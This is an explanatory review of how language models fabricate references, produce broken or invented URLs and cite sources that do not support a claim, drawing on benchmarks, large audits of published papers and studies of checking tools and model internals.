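Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. Birthdays are the main example in the paper. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument builds on an estimate by Alan Turing: the share of items that turn up exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. So if many birthdays appear only once, there are probably many more that the model never saw, and it will produce dates for those people too. The formal result, which holds with at least 99% probability,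 is

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|*E*<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

Here err is the model's error rate, and sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears only once. |*E*<sub>c</sub>| is the number of plausible wrong answers to a question *c* (364 for a birthday), and *N* is the number of training examples. The two middle terms are small when there are many wrong answers and many examples. The last term, δ, is the model's calibration error, or how far its probabilities are from the true frequencies. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated.

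The theorem assumes that the right answers are random. This fits DOIs and page numbers better than titles, which a model can partly infer from the topic. But in May 2025, when Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the title of Kalai's dissertation, without web search, each gave a different wrong title.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and an honest admission earns nothing. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

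*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

points for answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points and the same 10% guess loses eight points on average.

### Well-known papers are safer

If models cite papers from memory, they should recall famous ones best, because those papers' details appear in many reference lists. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checking all 100 by hand. Nineteen did not exist. Each reference scored 2 if it was fully correct, 1 if some details were wrong and 0 if the model had invented the paper. The more-cited half averaged 1.25 and the less-cited half 0.73. This comparison is partly circular, because invented papers presumably count as having few or no citations.

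The 81 real papers give better evidence. Among these, the logarithm of the citation count correlated strongly (*r* = 0.75) with how closely the model's version matched the true record. Above about 1,000 citations, the match was nearly word for word. That threshold comes from one model and one field, and there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere. But the pattern suggests that a model's memory is less accurate for little-known papers, which researchers most need help finding.

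### Controlled tests

In the largest test of this kind, *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. Each request was for 10, 20 or 30 references in a fixed format. Software then searched for the titles in bibliographic databases and on the web, and counted a reference as invalid if it found no close match. Of 331,809 references, 50.3% were counted as invalid. A manual check of 400 of these confirmed that 98% of them were invalid.

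| Model | Released | Invalid references |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | August 2025 | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 23.5% |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | September 2025 | 41.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59.5% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | June 2025 | 71.9% |
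| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | April 2025 | 78.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 80.0% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | June 2025 | 94.9% |

These models are now more than a year old, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The ranking also depends on the test. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten models on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language processing, and found rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick were in both studies. DeepSeek's rate was twice as high in Naser's test (28.9%), while Llama's was lower (33.5%).

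Model size probably explains some of these differences, since the larger model invented fewer references in both of Naser's comparisons within a model family. Newer models did not always do better; Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). The subject also has a large effect. Xu and colleagues found that, averaged over the 13 models, 28.8% of references were invalid in computational linguistics and 80.2% in digital libraries. DeepSeek's rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a miscellaneous category.

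Models are especially likely to invent references when citing recent work, because less of it is in their training data. *GhostCite* found that the share of invalid references rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025. All ten models Naser tested did 12 to 24 percentage points worse when asked for "recent and influential" references than when asked for "seminal and foundational" ones.

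The measured rate of fake references also depends on what counts as fake. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors counted as valid. Naser also compared authors and year, and used fewer sources. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that the software had rejected, eight were real, so Naser's rates of fake references are probably somewhat too high.

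Finally, asking for a fixed number of references can push a model to guess. If it remembers four suitable papers and the prompt asks for ten, it has to invent six or give fewer than ten. The models Naser tested could choose how many references to give, and the two from the GPT-5 family gave the fewest and had the lowest fabrication rates. When Naser asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation.

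In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) varied the citation requirements directly. They had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents and checked the references against online databases. Stricter requirements went with more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the result fits the quota explanation. It also means a low rate of fabricated references can simply reflect a text that cites little.

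### Fabricated references in published papers

Fabricated references should be far rarer in published papers than in a model's suggestions, because authors can check the suggestions before using them. This was true of papers from 2023, in which Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin (2026), in *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations*, found eight fabricated references among 127,063. Two much larger audits, both from May 2026, show a steep rise since 2023.

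Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published their study in *The Lancet*. It covers 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles, from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Software retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the citation. If the two didn't match, the software searched four databases for the cited title. It classified the reference as fabricated if the title was in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the title was real but the identifier was wrong. The system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it classified as fabricated was not.

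The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Of the affected papers, 91% had one or two fabricated references, but a few had many more. In a 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Their papers came from PubMed Central and from three archives of preprints, papers that authors post before peer review: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences). They searched for every title, whether or not it had an identifier. Some titles are always missing from databases because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they used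 the rate before language models became common as a baseline. In simplified form, the estimate for month *t* is

hallucinated references ≈ (*u*<sub>t</sub> − *u*<sub>0</sub>) × *n*<sub>t</sub>

where *u*<sub>t</sub> is the share of references without a match, *u*<sub>0</sub> is the baseline share, and *n*<sub>t</sub> is the number of references. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to December, the total for 2025 was 146,932.

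The wider coverage of the second audit explains only part of the gap between 4,046 and 146,932, because the two audits' rates differ even for PubMed Central. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025, which is roughly 0.013% of references at about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is about twenty times as high.

Much of this difference probably comes from identifiers. Topaz and colleagues could check only the 97.1 million of 125.6 million references that had one, and an invented work is less likely to have one than a real work. They also counted a reference only if it failed every check. Zhao and colleagues don't judge whether individual references are fake, so their estimate includes anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022, such as a change in the kinds of sources that authors cite. However, they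 accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so they can miss a fake that has already spread.

Naddaf and Quill's article offers a third estimate. *Nature* and the company Grounded AI screened about 4,000 publications from 2025, and journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Sixty-five cited at least one work that seemed not to exist. That is 1.6% of the sample, about seven times the rate that Topaz and colleagues found for 2025. A few hundred other publications that showed some sign of trouble went unchecked. The true number is therefore probably well above the *Lancet* count, but how far above is uncertain.

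### How much of this is due to AI

The timing suggests that language models are a cause. Both audits found that the steepest rise began around mid-2024, late enough for authors to have adopted the tools and journals to have published the resulting papers. Zhao and colleagues also found more hallucinated references in arXiv subfields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (*r* = 0.44), and the same pattern among individual papers. These are correlations, and fields that adopted AI quickly may differ in other ways, such as in how many inexperienced authors they have.

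Neither audit can show who or what invented a particular reference. Nonexistent works appeared in reference lists before ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 paper that cites a 2021 conference paper called "Heimdallr", which is not in that conference's complete proceedings. They also examined 56,381 papers from eight computer science conferences. On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had an invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. Topaz and colleagues also found patterns typical of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers. A paper mill may use a language model too, so the two explanations overlap.

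Authors occasionally confirm how a fake reference got into their paper. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dentistry paper had cited a work under his name that he didn't recognize. One of the paper's authors told *Nature* that a language model had suggested the reference and it had slipped in during drafting. The journal later corrected the error. AI is by far the most plausible main cause of the overall rise in fake references, but a single fake reference does not prove that its author used AI.

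### Looking references up

The obvious remedy is to search for each reference in a database such as Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, or OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Software splits the reference into title, authors and year, retrieves the closest record, and measures how well they match. Naser's score, out of 100, is

60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

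Title similarity is the number of words two titles share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The invented title "Canopy Cover and Heat in Small Towns" shares four of eleven words with Lindqvist and Hale's real title, "Street Trees and Afternoon Heat in Three Towns". A reference with the invented title, the right authors and the wrong year scores about 42, below the 80 that Naser requires for a confirmed match. With the real title, it scores exactly 80 and passes.

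These tools raise many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five of them on 104 references from three documents. Some of the problematic references were fabricated and others had wrong details.

| Tool | Problematic references found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
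| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Common causes of false flags were errors in extracting references from PDF files and gaps in the databases. A tool that flags half of all valid references is still useful to an author checking one list, but not to a journal that wants to use it to reject papers automatically.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does considerably better with a chain of agents. One extracts the details of a reference, another looks for it among references already checked, and others search the web and then scholarly databases. A judge agent accepts the reference only if all the key details match the record, so a real paper cited with a wrong author can count as fake. On 3,356 references from real manuscripts, the system caught 95% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound references, while GPT-5.2 caught 78% and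 wrongly flagged 48%. In a test with artificially altered references, GPT-5.2 had wrongly flagged no sound references, which suggests that such tests can make a checker look much better than it is.

Even a 5% false alarm rate is a problem when fakes are rare. Suppose a conference checks 10,000 references and 0.4% are fake, which is about Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv. CiteAudit would catch about 38 of the 40 fakes but also flag about 510 valid references, so someone would still have to check the flagged references by hand. Xu and colleagues needed 16 assistants and about a month to check 2,530 flagged references, of which 1,301 were valid.

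Chatbots are unreliable at checking references. Xu and colleagues had 13 models judge 100 known references with online search enabled, and the models were right only 38% of the time on average. Shi and colleagues noticed that general-purpose models do not reliably search even when instructed to.

Preventing invented references works better than catching them afterwards. Aaron Tay, a data services librarian at Singapore Management University, describes search tools that label each paper they retrieve and use ordinary code to reject any citation whose label doesn't match one of those papers. Tay informally checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found that all the works existed, though some references had minor errors. The code is essential because, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns, a model connected to a database can still corrupt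 the details as it copies them. Looking up a real paper doesn't show that it supports the claim it is cited for. Databases can also contain fakes. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

### Sanctions

In 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as hallucinated references. After the ban, arXiv will accept their work only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it first. The organizers of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, rejected submissions with confirmed hallucinated references. Among publishers, according to Naddaf and Quill, Springer Nature withdraws such submissions, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions.

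Penalties give authors a reason to check their references, but they work only if someone notices the nonexistent ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation. Peer review seems to remove an even smaller share, since 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals were still in the published version. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers, about three-quarters of the reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly. Papers often go uncorrected even after they are flagged. Topaz told ThePrint that this was true of 98.4% of those flagged in the *Lancet* audit.

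## Web addresses that never existed or no longer work

A model that searches the web can still cite a page that never existed, even though it has real addresses in its context. Unless software inserts the links, the model writes out each address itself, and nothing ensures that what it writes matches an address from the search.

Suppose the web address of Lindqvist and Hale's street tree paper ends in the year and an eight-digit article number. One wrong digit breaks the link, whereas a reader could still find the paper if an author's name were misspelled. If the model's notes no longer include the address, the model may build a new one from the journal's usual pattern. It may also cite a page from its training data without looking it up, and that address may be right, out of date or invented.

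*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* measured copying errors in bibliographic details, though not in web addresses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions, in three runs. With web search alone, 6.7% of its entries contained false details. For example, it changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" and made up page numbers. When the model took its data from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and wrote out the entries itself, none had false details but 36.5% were incomplete. Neither problem occurred when software saved the DBLP record directly to a file.

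Current chatbots mostly cite addresses that their search tools returned. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. About 5% of the addresses that ChatGPT and Claude cited were not among the search results, compared with less than 1% for Grok. The researchers could not identify such cases from DeepSeek's logs. Most of these extra addresses worked, including 89% of ChatGPT's. Many of ChatGPT's led to Wikipedia, where addresses are easy to write from memory because they contain the article's title.

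### Testing whether a page ever existed

The most detailed study of broken links in cited answers is by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Their test has two steps:

1. Request the page. The link counts as not opening if the server returns an error or the connection fails. They make an exception for error 403, which often means that a site blocks automated visitors.
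2. Look for a copy of each failed page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the URL is stale. If it has none, the URL counts as hallucinated.

The researchers ran the test on saved reports that the DeepResearch Bench team had collected in spring 2025. They analysed ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all built on models from 2024 and 2025.

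| System | URLs | Not opening | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deep research agents** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| **Search-augmented models** | | | | |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini Search Preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
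| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of URLs were hallucinated and 5% to 18% did not open. Rao and colleagues give the sample as 53,090 URLs from ten systems, but the counts for those ten add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the saved data. They left out 13 systems, including three whose URLs were all classified as hallucinated. They took this as a sign that those three had not really searched the web, but excluding them means that the 3% to 13% range describes a selected group.

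### Do research agents invent more links?

Together, the two deep research agents had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent working over many steps may blend patterns from addresses it has read and produce plausible-looking new ones.

The combined figure is weak evidence about agents in general, because Gemini's agent produced about nine in ten of the two agents' hallucinated URLs. Its rate was almost three times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent, however, had a lower rate (3.5%) than OpenAI's search-augmented models (5.4% to 8.8%). Rao and colleagues say this may be because OpenAI's agent was allowed to cite only pages it had visited, but they could not check that from outside.

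The number of bad links matters to a reader as well as the rate. Gemini's agent gave about 113 URLs per report, around 15 of which would count as hallucinated under this test. OpenAI's agent gave about 41, of which one or two would.

### What stale links suggest about retrieval

A search tool can return a page that has already disappeared if it works from a stored index of the web. OpenAI, for instance, lets developers turn off live access so that its tool uses only cached or indexed pages. We should therefore expect some stale links even from a system that really searches. About two-thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's agent were stale, as were about three-fifths of those from the two Claude models. Rao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the systems did retrieve the links, from an index that is partly out of date.

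The four search-augmented OpenAI models gave roughly 110 broken links in total. None had an archived copy, so none counted as stale. Rao and colleagues think these models may have written some addresses without relying on their search results.

This is plausible, but the split between stale and hallucinated links is indirect evidence. A model can produce a stale link without searching, by remembering an address from training that has since stopped working. A system could also appear to have no stale links because it adds a tracking tag to the end of each address, while the archive may hold the page only under the untagged address. The search logs would settle the question, but Rao and colleagues had only the finished reports.

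Distinguishing hallucinated links from stale ones is still useful because they need different fixes. A developer can prevent hallucinated links by restricting the model to addresses it has retrieved. For stale links, the developer can use a fresher index or link to the archived copy.

### Is the hallucination rate really a lower bound?

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds, and some errors do make the rates too low. A website may return its home page instead of an error when a page doesn't exist, so an invented address seems to work. The archive may also have saved an error page at an invented address, which makes the address look stale.

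The researchers concede in a footnote that a real page counts as hallucinated if it vanished before anyone archived it, which raises the rate. Ignoring 403 errors hardly lowers it, because when they opened 383 such pages from another sample in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites. They do count connection errors as failures, but about half of 65 pages with such errors in the same check were not dead.

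Amani and colleagues' data allow a more direct test because they show which addresses came from search results. The researchers used a similar archive check, but counted a link as hallucinated only if the server returned a "not found" error. In their controlled experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited 6,790 URLs, all of which came from its search tool. The check still classified 121 of them (1.8%) as hallucinated, even though the model had not invented them. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, about 97% of the URLs classified as hallucinated had also come from search results.

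Errors of this size could explain much of the 3% rates in Rao and colleagues' table, but could hardly explain the 13.3% rate for Gemini's agent. The table's rates are better treated as estimates that could be too high or too low.

The newer systems in Amani and colleagues' study had lower overall rates of hallucinated URLs, at most about 2%. Some of the improvement may be real, but they also used a narrower definition and studied chatbot answers instead of long reports. Some dead links are normal. In *New Study*, an analysis of 16 million cited URLs by the marketing software company Ahrefs, Law (2025) found that 2.38% of the URLs ChatGPT cited led to a "page not found" error, compared with a baseline of 0.84%.

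### Differences between academic fields

Rao and colleagues compared fields using ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 answered the questions with web search, producing 168,021 URLs. Overall, 8.2% of the URLs did not open. The table shows the rates for some fields.

| Field | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | All three |
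|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 10.2% | 11.3% | 11.7% | 11.4% |
| Classical studies | 7.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% | 11.1% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 5.3% | 17.4% | 7.1% | 10.8% |
| Psychology | 4.6% | 14.7% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| History | 3.9% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| Engineering and technology | 2.5% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Business | 3.0% | 5.0% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| All 32 fields | 4.2% | 9.4% | 8.5% | 8.2% |

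These figures measure something different from the hallucination rates above, because Rao and colleagues took the URLs from the output of the search tools, not from the text of the answers. For GPT-5.1 they used OpenAI's list of all the pages the model had consulted, cited or not. The differences probably reflect how quickly pages disappear in each field and how up to date each search index was, more than any tendency to invent addresses. The study gives no hallucination rates for this sample.

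Rao and colleagues suggest that medical links fail often because clinical guidelines change and healthcare organisations rebuild their websites, while business pages are more stable. They call medicine a problem for all three models, but GPT-5.1's medical links failed less often than its links overall, and the high average for medicine comes largely from Claude. The rate for theology is less certain than most, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1% to 14.6%.

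GPT-5.1's rate is more uncertain because 18% of its URLs led to Reddit, which limits automated requests. After spot checks, the researchers counted all of these links as working. Leaving them out would raise the model's overall rate of non-working links from 8.5% to 10.4%.

### Letting models check their own links

Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a small program that a model can use to check links while it writes. According to its page on PyPI, a public directory of Python software, the program classifies a link as live if the server returns the page normally. If the server returns error 404 ("not found"), the program searches the Wayback Machine for an archived copy. If it finds one, it classifies the link as dead and returns the copy's address. Otherwise, it classifies the link as likely hallucinated. Any other server response counts as unknown.

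The researchers gave the tool to three models and had them answer 435 of the ExpertQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could search and check links in the same turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write its answer before checking the links because Google's interface did not allow both tools at once.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool | Status unknown with the tool |
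|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The tool clearly helped, but "below 1%" counts only links it confirmed as broken. Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open 600 links of unknown status from their earlier sample, and 11% were dead. If the same share applies here, the unknown links would add roughly two percentage points to the rates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one point to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The published figures also conflict. A separate breakdown of the links each model proposed lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's as likely hallucinated, three times the total broken-link rate reported for its final answers. The breakdown may include links the model later dropped.

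A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse in a preliminary experiment. It called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 hallucinated URLs remained, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were broken. Software could avoid this by blocking flagged links itself instead of relying on the model to drop them.

Software that inserts the addresses itself, like the script in *Grounded Citations*, prevents invented links but not links to pages that have disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited only addresses from its search tool, and about 1% of them no longer worked. A careful system would also check that each page still opens before delivering the report.

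A working link does not show that the page supports the claim. Rao and colleagues did not test whether the pages still linked after their repair experiment supported the sentences citing them. A model that learns that a link is dead could replace it with any working page on the same subject. If the link to Lindqvist and Hale's paper failed, a city brochure on planting trees would pass a check for dead links even if it contained no temperature measurements. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and found that every link worked, but fewer than half of its citations passed a check against the source.

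## Real sources attached to claims they do not support

When a source does not support the sentence that cites it, the sentence may be wrong. But a model can also write a correct sentence with the right source in its context and then cite a different one. Finding an answer is a separate task from working out which documents a reader would need to confirm it, and a model can be good at the first and poor at the second.

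### Separating wrong answers from wrong citations

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, distinguish response failure from citation failure using a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", that is response failure, because no choice of citations can support the answer. If it answers "28 March 2004" but doesn't cite the document about the capital, that is citation failure, because the answer is right but a reader can't fully confirm it from the cited sources.

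Most citation scores mix the two, because a wrong sentence and a badly cited one both count as unsupported. To separate them, Buchmann and Gurevych built CITECONTROL, a benchmark of questions with known answers and known evidence. For each question the model receives about 20 documents, most of them irrelevant, and has to answer with citations. The main score covers only the questions that the model answered correctly. If *E* is the set of documents needed to confirm the answer and *C*<sub>k</sub> is the model's first *k* citations, then

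recall = |*E* ∩ *C*<sub>k</sub>| / |*E*|

Recall here is the share of needed documents that the model cites, whereas in ALCE it is the share of statements with full support. A model that cites only the report of the coup scores 1/2. The limit *k* stops a model from getting full marks by citing all 20 documents. Because the needed documents are known in advance, the test doesn't depend on a model judge.

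CITECONTROL varies how the answer relates to the evidence. Its questions come from four sets:

- RepliQA: one document contains the answer word for word.
- BoolQ-M: one document settles a yes-or-no question, so the answer does not appear word for word.
- MuSiQue: the model has to follow a chain of two to four documents, as in the Kinshasa example. The last one contains the answer.
- NeoQA: some questions need a chain of two documents. Others ask for the time between two events, so the model has to combine two dates into an answer that neither document contains.

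The table gives recall on correctly answered questions for nine of the 18 models. The last column gives the share of MuSiQue questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA | MuSiQue answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4% | 44.6% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 54.3% | 61.6% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 98.8% | 49.1% | 61.4% | 29.6% |
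| Phi-4 | 99.2% | 99.4% | 75.4% | 72.2% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.6% | 99.8% | 68.0% | 80.8% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 81.4% | 54.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6% | 100% | 74.2% | 91.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 99.6% | 99.9% | 80.5% | 91.0% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 68.6% |

When one document is enough to answer a question, every model with more than three billion parameters almost always cites it, but all 18 models do worse when the answer depends on several documents. Even GPT-5.2 failed to cite 13% of the documents needed for the MuSiQue questions it answered correctly.

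Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B show most clearly that answering and citing are separate abilities. They answered almost the same share of MuSiQue questions correctly, but Phi-4 cited 75% of the needed documents and Llama-3.1-8B cited only 54%. The two abilities are still related, since answer scores and citation recall correlated strongly across models and question sets (*r* = 0.745).

Leaving out wrong answers raised Qwen3-32B's recall on MuSiQue from 62.5% to 76.1%. But it also means that each model is graded on a different and probably easier set of questions. In the extreme case, Qwen3-0.6B answered only about 1% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, or roughly 27, so its recall of 50% there means little.

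### Why models cite too few documents

On MuSiQue and NeoQA, most models cited something but gave fewer citations than the answer needed. They usually cited the last document in the chain, which contains the answer, and were much more likely to leave out the earlier ones. In the Kinshasa example, the date appears in the report of the coup, so the model cites that report and omits the page that identifies the capital.

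Models can correctly cite a document that doesn't contain their answer word for word, as the near-perfect scores on BoolQ-M show. They seem to have more difficulty when they need two documents and only one contains the answer. On NeoQA, most models cited better when neither document contained the answer than when one did. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that the exact match leads the model to favor one document over the other.

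The same thing could easily happen in the street tree report. Suppose it says, "In the largest of the three towns, tree-lined streets were 2 °C cooler on July afternoons." Lindqvist and Hale's paper gives the temperature difference, but a census page shows which town is largest. If the model cites only the paper, the claim about the town's size has no support, even though the model read both sources and the sentence is correct.

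Two ordinary search methods, given both the question and the correct answer, didn't show the same steady decline towards the start of the chain. The question often shares words with the first documents, so searching with it finds them. This suggests that using the question as well as the finished sentence would improve the search for evidence.

Models fail on CITECONTROL even though it doesn't involve reading hundreds of pages or passing findings between agents. A research agent may do both, which gives it more chances to go wrong.

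### How one model decides whether to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find the parts that decide whether it writes a citation. They used activation patching. As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, for each token in each layer. Patching copies some of these numbers from one run into another to see whether the output changes. The experiment works like this:

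1. The model receives the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", and an instruction to cite the document only if it is relevant. The researchers save the activations.
2. They run the same prompt with an irrelevant document, a factual sentence of the same form. The model should now answer from memory without a citation.
3. They copy one set of activations from the first run into the second and check whether the model becomes more likely to start a citation. They also copy in the other direction, to see whether the citation disappears.

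To measure the effect, they compare the model's scores for two possible next tokens, an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence. Let *d* be the bracket's score minus the full stop's. The effect of a patch is

(*d*<sub>patched</sub> − *d*<sub>irrelevant</sub>) / (*d*<sub>relevant</sub> − *d*<sub>irrelevant</sub>)

If *d* is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after the patch, the patch has restored half of the difference.

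Van Dort and Heuss found that many parts of the model contribute to citation, in roughly three stages, and that no single part controls it. In the first layer, the model enriches its representation of "Uganda" in the document, then passes this on to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the activations at that one word in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question is worded identically in both runs. The middle layers, roughly 10 to 20, seem to do further checks. Finally, later layers raise the score of the bracket relative to the full stop.

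The process is easy to disrupt but hard to trigger, possibly because several conditions must all hold. Corrupting one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation effect, but restoring a single head usually recovered only 10% to 30%.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citation relies heavily on matching names between the question and the document, and that it can run alongside the process that produces the answer. The activations at the answer were not among the strongest influences on the citation. This would explain how a model can answer correctly and cite badly, but they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so the evidence is incomplete. Their test also favoured name matching. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so finding "Uganda" was enough to tell the two runs apart. A document that mentions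 Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test.

Adjusting the components changed the model's behaviour, so they do affect citation. Multiplying the output of those that promote citation by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Reducing others to 0.6 of their strength removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations, but slightly fewer answers were correct.

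The study covers one small model, and its analysis used one document at a time. When van Dort and Heuss tried the same adjustment on 6,808 questions that each needed several documents, the share of answers with exactly the right citations rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. That is a large relative gain, but almost all the answers still had incomplete or wrong citations.

### Correct citations for answers from memory

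If a model can answer and cite through partly separate processes, it can also correctly cite a source it did not use. Suppose a model learned from a blog post in its training data that trees cool streets by 2 °C on July afternoons. A user asks about this, and the search returns Lindqvist and Hale's paper, which gives the same figure. The model writes the figure from memory, then cites the paper because the figures match. The paper supports the sentence, so the citation would pass every check described so far.

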